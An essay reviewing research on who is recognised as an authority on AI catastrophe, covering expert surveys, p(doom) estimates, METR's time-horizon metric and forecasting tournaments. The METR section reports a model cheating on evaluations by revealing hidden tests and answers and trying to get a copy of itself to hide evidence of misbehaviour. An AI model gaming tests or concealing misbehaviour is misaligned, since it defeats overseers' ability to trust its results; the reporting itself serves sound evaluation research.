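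Turner can set a standard for audiences without contradicting himself. He doesn't rank experts by competence, but he cares whether the public can refuse their claims, and people can refuse sensibly only if they have some evidence of how well the experts have done. A published record of forecasts would make an audience's acceptance better informed. The audience would still decide whether to use the record, as did the television producers who kept inviting the worst forecasters in Tetlock's study.

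Carr can ask whether a performance of expertise succeeds, and in her account a performance involves an object as well as onlookers. She could therefore ask what happens when someone checks a wine taster's judgment against the label. She mostly leaves that question alone, in keeping with the symmetry rule. To answer it, she would need to know something about wine as well as how people talk about it.

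Collins and Evans can test whether someone has mastered what a group knows, but their test can't rank one group above another, which is what the judges in the Bendectin cases needed. Eyal can use the accuracy studies most directly, because they measure how well people do a stated task. The studies also support his view that capacity often lies in an arrangement rather than a person. After discussion, the average answer of each of Burgman's groups was about as accurate as its most highly regarded member's, or more accurate. But accuracy can serve as the standard only where people agree on the task and can eventually score the answers, so Eyal has reason to deny that citizens can use his theory to decide whom to believe about anything else.

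## Who is recognised as an authority on AI catastrophe, and by whom?

In March 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. In May 2023 Bengio and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign, and later that year he put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent.

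Computer scientists honoured all three for the same achievement, so the prize doesn't help a listener decide which of them to believe about catastrophe. Nobody can score their answers the way Burgman and colleagues scored their workshop groups, because no such catastrophe has happened. Listeners therefore have to rely on signs of standing, and several social scientists have asked how the people who warn of AI catastrophe acquired their standing.

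### Famous people from other fields

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 through the press and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. In 2014 Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. Galanos calls such people "expanding experts", whose knowledge of their own fields is undisputed but whose knowledge of AI is questionable. He concludes that their statements shaped how governments wrote about AI while specialists were largely missing from the debate, and recommends that governments involve AI experts.

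Hawking published his first warning in the Independent newspaper in May 2014 with three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. But the headline named only Hawking. Credit for the argument seems to have depended more on fame than on where the argument came from.

Specialists also had their own interests at stake. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 of them in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They disagreed about what AI is and complained that public excitement could harm their research, because people would expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Yet many admitted to exaggerating a little to win grants.

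By 2023 some of the best-known warnings came from inside the field. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos attributes much of this change to Hinton. Specialists in neural networks had long avoided the label "AI", partly for fear of raising unrealistic expectations. Hinton began using the label again and became a regular commentator on existential risk. Meanwhile researchers in the older, symbolic tradition, who program computers with explicit rules, remembered how funding had collapsed after earlier waves of excitement, and often criticised talk of AI as an existential threat. An old rivalry over how to build AI may therefore influence researchers' views of catastrophe.

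### A community with its own institutions

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied people who won recognition first from one another. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), they describe what they call an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, and on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that four practices sustain the community:

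- Members discuss AI on web forums and get career advice from organisations such as 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board and ranks the world's problems by importance, tractability and neglect.
- They publish forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to go wrong.
- They write research papers, many of which they post online without peer review.
- They hold prize competitions. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund, a charity tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would greatly change its estimates of AI risk. The exchange collapsed two months later, before the fund had awarded the prize.

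In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, Ahmed says the AI safety community was fairly small when her team began studying it in 2022. Many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of the people she interviewed struck her as very earnest, and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. Many seemed to want a place where they could talk about the risks of AI and have others take them seriously. According to CITP, a Princeton research centre, the team also studied the daily work of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

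The AI-risk community recognises expertise through processes like those Carr describes. A newcomer learns the vocabulary, other members judge her posts, and a fellowship or a job makes their judgement official. Archaeology students and astrologers' apprentices go through the same processes, so the resemblance can't show whether the members know what they are talking about.

#### What safety researchers answer

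Some safety researchers accept much of this description and explain how it came about. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, quotes several of them. Transformer is an online publication whose main funder also funds much of the field. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he thinks is far too slow for research on the newest systems.

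In 2023 Krueger reported why safety researchers outside universities said they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because it means that the authors and the audience are the same people. Members of the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of the discussion site LessWrong, admit newcomers who have earned their trust, and a job in alignment is not enough. Their recognition is more informative than fame because they have at least read the newcomer's work. But people who share an assumption are unlikely to notice that it is wrong, even when they read one another's work carefully.

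*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed's point that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes a code of conduct in response. Researchers would have to publish the materials behind their results, document their claims and disclose how they had tried to make a system misbehave, so that outsiders could check their work. The code would help most with experiments on existing systems, and less with arguments about systems that nobody has built, because researchers usually have nothing to publish beyond the argument itself.

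The AI safety community is also less uniform than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that the 17 safety experts interviewed were more divided than outsiders might infer. The interviewer warns that the sample was informal and that everyone in it already accepted to some degree that AI could be an existential risk.

#### Reviews of what the warners write

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI Going Rogue?*, reviewed the academic literature on AI as an existential risk. Their September 2024 search of two large journal databases found 233 entries, and after removing duplicates and marginal items they read 81 papers closely. They found bold claims with little support, and many authors who pictured AI as something like a person. They say that well-known scientists lend the warnings legitimacy, and they describe how the warnings reached politics. In September 2023 Ursula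 von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's language to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission chose Bengio to chair a working group on rules for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, helped draft a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed.

Bareis and colleagues review only peer-reviewed work, though they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. A safety researcher could fairly object that they judged the field by papers it barely relies on. Bareis and colleagues could reply that people who avoid peer review can hardly complain when a review excludes work that hasn't passed it.

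Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, chose texts for their authors' public authority. Their 31 texts, mostly from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, include 13 by enthusiasts for AI, 10 by people they call catastrophists, 5 by critics of both and 3 that present several views. They argue that such texts treat human and machine intelligence as comparable, describe AI as an agent but overlook the people who build it, and present the future in ways that leave voters little to decide. This usefully describes what enthusiasts and catastrophists share. But a sample chosen by prominence shows the debate the public saw, and many people who warn of catastrophe may reason more carefully than the few whom newspapers quote.

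### Four groups claim the question

A dispute over jurisdiction underlies these studies. Machine-learning researchers, safety researchers, forecasters and scholars of present harms each say or imply that the question of AI catastrophe is theirs to answer.

Machine-learning researchers claim authority on AI catastrophe because they build the systems. They acted on this claim as early as 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent successors, and about large-scale loss of control.

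Safety researchers answer that building AI does not qualify anyone to judge its risks. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts sceptics from the field under the heading "Wrong Experts". He argues that AI researchers usually know one branch of their subject, such as computer vision, and that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on security. He compares this to construction, where someone who knows everything about cement may know nothing about where to put a building's emergency exits. He would also discount the views of people with no relevant training, whichever side they take.

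Yampolskiy is right that competence at one task doesn't automatically carry over to another. Tetlock's specialists, for example, forecast events in their own region no better than well-informed outsiders. But the analogy with emergency exits also counts against him. Fire-safety engineers can study past fires and time people as they leave a building. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about present ones, because nobody can test systems that don't exist. He also defines denial of AI risk as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, and he finds that consensus mainly in the AI safety community. Many people join that community because they already think the risk is real, so we should expect its members to agree on this, just as we would expect theologians to agree that God exists.

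The question also has parts that belong to different fields. Machine-learning researchers are largely the people to judge whether present training methods can produce a system that plans far ahead. Safety researchers have thought longest about what such a system might do to keep its goals. Neither group has special knowledge of how armies, regulators or electricity companies would respond. No single expert covers every step of an argument that combines these questions, just as no single expert covered every aspect of the caesium contamination of Cumbrian sheep in 1986.

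Forecasters claim authority on AI catastrophe because they have practised putting probabilities on uncertain events and can show track records on other questions. Their claim depends on how far skill at questions that are settled within a year carries over to one that may not be settled for decades.

Scholars in the field often called AI ethics study present harms, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two arguments that divide them from safety researchers. The distraction argument is that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. The scoping argument is that recommendations from the ethics side, such as calls for justice, are too general for an engineer to build into a system.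 Each group can therefore be competent in its own subject and still think the other is working on the wrong problem and should give way.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written papers with whom. About 83 per cent of the links joined authors in the same category, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two categories.

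These figures probably exaggerate the divide in one way, because the study classed 51 per cent of the authors in the network as "mixed", meaning that their papers used vocabulary from both lists. They probably understate it in another way, because the study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where many safety researchers do most of their writing, so the authors with the fewest links to the ethics side may not appear in it.

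The groups also compete over the name of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple view that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that view, someone who studies biased hiring software is a safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that this conflicts with a tendency in the field to define safety by catastrophic risks from future systems. An official who wants advice on "AI safety" will consult different people depending on which meaning she has in mind. Hughes would have seen this as a struggle over a mandate, meaning the right to define the problem.

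### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

If safety researchers are right that builders of AI haven't studied its risks, a survey should show it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence. Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field took part. There were very few of them, and the average answers he reports for the group are all consistent with exactly seven respondents.

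Field asked participants how well they knew eight terms, four from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the six least familiar terms, with the percentage of participants who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33 | 30 |
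| Scalable oversight | Methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58 | 63 |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63 | 70 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, as a goal for AI | 77 | 80 |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data | 43 | 26 |
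| Markov random fields | A way of modelling how many variables depend on one another | 41 | 44 |

Unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence matters because the idea is central to many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. If almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, a system can be dangerous without being malicious. Someone who doesn't know the idea may be rejecting a weaker argument than the one safety researchers make. But about two in five of the respondents also didn't know two standard machine learning terms, so the survey results partly reflect how specialised the whole field has become.

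People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63 per cent of respondents were unfamiliar with the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to worry more about AI. The better they knew "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

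A correlation of 0.23 is weak, since it explains about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The seven or so safety researchers could have produced much of it by themselves, because they presumably knew the terms and were far more worried than anyone else. Their average answer to the statement about switching off a misbehaving AI was so low that none of them can have agreed with it.

Even a strong correlation between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI catastrophe could have several explanations. People may study the arguments and find them convincing, or people who already worry may choose to study them. In most subjects, interest comes first in this second way. Astrologers know more astrological terms than other people and also think better of astrology, but few of us conclude that learning the terms would persuade us. Some people may also have read the arguments about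 AI years ago, thought them poor and forgotten the vocabulary.

Field's survey included a small test of the first explanation. Participants read one of four short texts and then answered the questions about risk again. Three of the texts were warnings, including an excerpt by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the warnings and the article. This counts against the idea that sceptics need only hear the arguments to be persuaded. But reading for a few minutes is not the same as studying the arguments, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text.

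Ahmed's interviews fit both explanations, since recruits typically read a book or some blogs before they joined, but they chose to read them. A better test would follow people over time. MATS, a training programme in alignment research, now rejects most of its applicants, so a researcher could compare those who just got in with those who just missed. Both groups would have been interested to begin with, so if only the first became more worried, the training would be the likely cause, though this wouldn't show that their new beliefs were true.

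A sceptic could also use Field's data to argue that worry about AI stems from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Field reasonably explains this gap by their interest in future systems rather than present ones. A sceptic who hasn't heard of scalable oversight could likewise explain that gap by his interest in present systems.

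### Turner's audiences on both sides

Turner's typology of audiences does not deal with AI catastrophe. Applied to this dispute, it puts people from both sides under every heading.

| Audience | People who warn of catastrophe | People who doubt it or oppose rules based on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | Hinton and Bengio, through the success of neural networks | LeCun, through the same success |
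| A personal following | Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays and Harry Potter fan fiction drew many researchers into the field | Michael Shermer, who founded the magazine *Skeptic* |
| A group that already shares the speaker's assumptions | Writers on LessWrong | Critics addressing scholars who already see talk of extinction as a distraction |
| The public, with a backer who wants it persuaded | Staff of safety organisations that donors fund | Investors and company researchers who would lose from strict rules |
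| Officials with discretion | Bengio, as chair of the European working group | Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the Californian bill, and whose advice the governor sought when he vetoed it |

The top row shows the weakness of relying on general recognition. The public recognises neural-network researchers as experts because it has seen what their systems do, and it then extends that recognition to whatever they say about a catastrophe it hasn't seen.

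People who warn of AI catastrophe have also moved from one row of the table to another. Donors paid for most safety research at first, much as Carnegie and Rockefeller helped to pay for New York's Bureau of Municipal Research, and then governments set up institutes. According to the count in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, public funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Safety researchers who once had to persuade strangers now advise officials who already accept their terms. Turner's worry about advisers whom the public never meets therefore applies to them more than it did, and it applies equally to the sceptics whom officials consult.

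### When does the story of someone's rise discredit their claim?

Many writers in this dispute explain how their opponents came to be heard and invite readers to trust those opponents less. Philosophers call this debunking. In its usual form, which Guy Kahane set out in 2011, the argument is that a belief is unjustified because whatever caused it would have produced it whether or not it was true. Critics often show only that a belief has a cause and leave out the claim that the cause would have produced it even if it were false. The argument depends on that claim, because true beliefs have causes too. For example, a doctor's belief that smoking causes cancer comes from a medical school that somebody funded.

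The same condition applies to recognition. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a warner's argument is sound, and then learns that the warner has become a recognised authority. How much this should change her estimate depends on how likely the warner was to win recognition with a sound argument compared with an unsound one.

| Chance of recognition if the argument is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Listener's estimate that it is sound, after learning of the recognition |
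|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 60 per cent | 4 per cent |

In the first row, recognition is three times as likely if the argument is sound, so the odds that it is sound triple, from 1:9 (10 per cent) to 3:9 (25 per cent). If a critic shows that the warner would have won recognition whether or not the argument was sound, the second row applies. The recognition is then no evidence either way, and the listener's estimate returns to her original 10 per cent, not to zero. To push it below 10 per cent, the critic must show that the third row applies, meaning that people reward bad arguments of this kind more than good ones.

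Galanos's account of 2014 meets the condition well. Newspapers would have reported almost anything Hawking said about the end of the human race, so the headlines were not evidence that he was right. They also did not make Russell's argument in the same article any better or worse.

Ahmed's explanation is less secure. She says that the community's ideas would not have suddenly gained public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from its philanthropies. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the philanthropists believed the ideas. Effective altruists gave to malaria nets and deworming before many of them turned to AI, which suggests that some argument changed their minds, though arguments can persuade people without being sound. Ahmed also says that sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned when they saw ChatGPT. She regards its release as a marketing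 stunt, but those sceptics were responding to what the system could do, and a weaker one would presumably have convinced fewer of them.

Yampolskiy uses the same kind of argument against sceptics. He compares AI companies with tobacco companies and says that researchers whose careers depend on AI will find it hard to accept that it is dangerous. Others say that companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. The same commercial interest can't explain both the warnings and the denials unless someone shows why it leads one person to warn and another to deny. A former OpenAI researcher made a more specific and more useful claim, telling Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. If so, optimistic papers from OpenAI deserve less weight than pessimistic ones.

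Hinton's case shows that the condition is incomplete. He was famous for his work on neural networks decades before he warned about them, so he would have had his standing whether or not the warning was true. That doesn't make his opinion worthless, because he earned the standing for knowledge that bears on part of the question. A debunker has to show either that this knowledge is irrelevant or that he would have issued the warning whatever the evidence. His own account is evidence against the second possibility. He said in 2023 that he had thought AI was thirty to fifty years or more from surpassing people, and that recent systems had changed his mind. LeCun, however, saw the same systems and did not change his mind.

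Predictions raise a further difficulty, because a future catastrophe can't influence what anyone believes today. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they base their calculations on the present orbits of the earth and moon, which also cause the eclipse. Likewise, the fact that people recognise someone who warns of an AI catastrophe as an authority can be evidence of that catastrophe only if their recognition depends on something that exists now and would help cause it, such as a tendency of AI systems to deceive the people who test them.

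Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made an objection of this kind in 2025, which Transformer quotes. They noticed that a small, close-knit group had written most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme against their users. They take the risk seriously and want better experiments, but they said such authors may over-interpret what they see, as researchers did fifty years ago when they taught sign language to apes. In the best-known ape project, Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, thought that his chimpanzee Nim was making sentences. In 1979, after studying the videotapes he had kept, he reported that Nim had mostly been copying signs his teachers had just made.

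## What stands behind that recognition that can be tested?

Terrace could correct himself about Nim because he had kept the videotapes. People who warn of AI catastrophe, and people who dismiss it, can offer that kind of check for only some of their claims. Eyal, writing about autism, asks what must be in place for someone to do any given expert task. The question also applies to assessing the risk of AI catastrophe, where the answer differs from one part of the task to another.

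| Part of the task | What it needs | Whether others can repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what AI systems can do | Test problems, people to attempt the same problems, access to the systems | Yes, given the problems and the access |
| Finding dangerous behaviour | Access to the systems, records of what they did, agreement on what counts as dangerous | Partly, because a system may act differently when it detects a test |
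| Estimating the probability of a catastrophe | Past cases, or a model of how catastrophes happen that has already made correct predictions | No, because neither exists |

Someone can therefore be demonstrably good at measuring AI systems without having shown any ability to say how likely a catastrophe is.

### How METR gets a number

METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a figure called the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The figure does not measure how long the system itself works, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do.

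Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight.

These times come mostly from people who did the tasks. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions as the AI. The first version of the figure used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For each task METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task.

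Leaving out the people who failed probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Hiring people who have never seen the code makes tasks look longer than they are for the staff who work on it every day. When METR compared the two groups on repairs to its own software, the outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long.

The AI system then tries each task several times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a curve to them, assuming that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. If *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *k* measures how steeply they fall. For example, if *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the system has even odds on a two-hour task, odds of 2:1 on a one-hour task (a 67 per cent chance) and 1:2 on a four-hour task (33 per cent). Its 80 per cent horizon, where the odds are 4:1,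 is half an hour.

By this method, the best system in early 2025 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 50 per cent success rate is an average over very different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

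This is a traceable chain of the kind Latour described, and sceptics have followed it back. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's published data to show that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best systems of 2025 were improving. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) the same month, complained that many people overstate how precise the figures are. In March, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) described a mistake in METR's curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent.

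Outsiders can't check every step. METR keeps most of the tasks private to prevent AI companies from training their systems on them, so critics have to take METR's word that the tasks are sensible.

### When the system cheats

In June 2026 a different link in the chain failed when METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

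METR then had to decide what to do with these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

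All three figures come from the same test. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, so almost any horizon up to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work) fits the remaining data. METR had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

How to score cheating on a task depends on what someone wants to know. An employer who wants to hand over programming work should count it as failure. Someone worried about catastrophe may care more about what a system can do when it ignores its instructions. For that purpose, a successful exploit is evidence of ability, though not of the ability the task's author meant to measure.

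METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

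When the measurement failed, METR relied instead on judgement and on the word of the company whose product it was testing. METR said where it did this, so readers can discount the conclusion and still accept the observation that the model cheated.

Detecting the cheating is also an example of finding dangerous behaviour. OpenAI told METR about other incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these, since worse behaviour would probably have come to light too. But METR said it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

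METR argues that outside tests before a release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its behaviour, and that doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Testers with that access could plant known misbehaviour and see whether the company's monitors catch it, as airport inspectors send dummy weapons through security. If the monitors catch nearly everything they plant, a fall in detected misbehaviour is good news. Without such a test, the argument for concern can look impossible to refute, because misbehaviour and its absence both count in its favour.

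### What is behind "5 per cent"

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

Journalists and politicians often quote the 5 per cent figure. A reader can trace it to the 1,321 people who answered this question, but not to their reasoning, because the question asked only for a number. The answers also depended on the wording. When another version asked only about catastrophes caused by people failing to control AI, the median rose to 10 per cent, although this version covers fewer outcomes than the first. At the Harvard event that gives the 2026 paper its title, the audience answered a similar question before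 the speakers began, and the mean was 50.5 per cent. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend.

Famous individuals' estimates are no easier to trace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several:

- Paul Christiano, 46 per cent
- Holden Karnofsky, 50 per cent
- Dan Hendrycks, more than 80 per cent
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, more than 95 per cent
- Roman Yampolskiy, 99.9 per cent

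*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe give no time limit, and that some people mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of control. Field gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99 per cent, or odds of 99:1. A figure of 99.9 per cent would mean odds of 999:1, about ten times higher, yet nothing anyone has observed could show which is nearer the truth. The paper nonetheless argues that subjective estimates are useful for setting priorities. That is reasonable for a government that must decide now, but it makes the estimates inputs to a decision rather than findings.

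*The Economics of p(doom) (2025)* breaks p(doom), the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, into four components. It reports no known expert estimates for any of them, so it uses rough guesses that add up to the totals experts have stated. The total therefore comes first, the reverse of the order in METR's chain.

A few people have published the reasoning behind their estimates. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming each time that the earlier steps had happened.

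| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act well enough to gain real power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
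| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Listing them separately is much better than giving a bare number, because a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see the effect. Raising the two 40 per cent figures to 60, for example, gives nearly 12 per cent. Carlsmith said in 2022 that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

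Some lines of the estimate also connect to things people can test. Time horizons bear on the first, and tests for dangerous behaviour bear on the third and fourth. Nobody has measured anything that bears directly on the fifth, which depends on how armies, governments and companies would respond to something they have never faced. The whole estimate therefore depends on Carlsmith's opinion for at least one very important step.

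### Four months of argument

If nobody can check these probabilities directly, one option is to ask people who have forecast other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that closed within about two years, and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

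Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and could earn money for writing persuasive reasons. Nobody could score the long-range answers until 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The table gives the median estimates, and the specialists in its last row are those who work on AI.

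| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

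Karger and colleagues, who include Tetlock, think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that the facts will embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

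Participants have offered more ordinary explanations. Most of the debate took place in written comments, replies could take more than a week, and some people had lost track of the discussion by the time an answer came. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These explanations are compatible with the first, and they make the tournament weaker evidence that the disagreement cannot be resolved by argument.

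The specialists' higher estimates may also partly reflect their background and outlook. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is influenced all three.

Question wording affected answers even more than in the 2023 survey, at least among the public. In a separate poll, the median estimate of one extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds and gave different examples. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the organisers did not test this in the tournament.

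The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller format. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected one of their best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 point. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after such a finding.

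### What three years of results can show

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither group beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did considerably better than individuals, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

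Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On four AI tests, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which specialists had given 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

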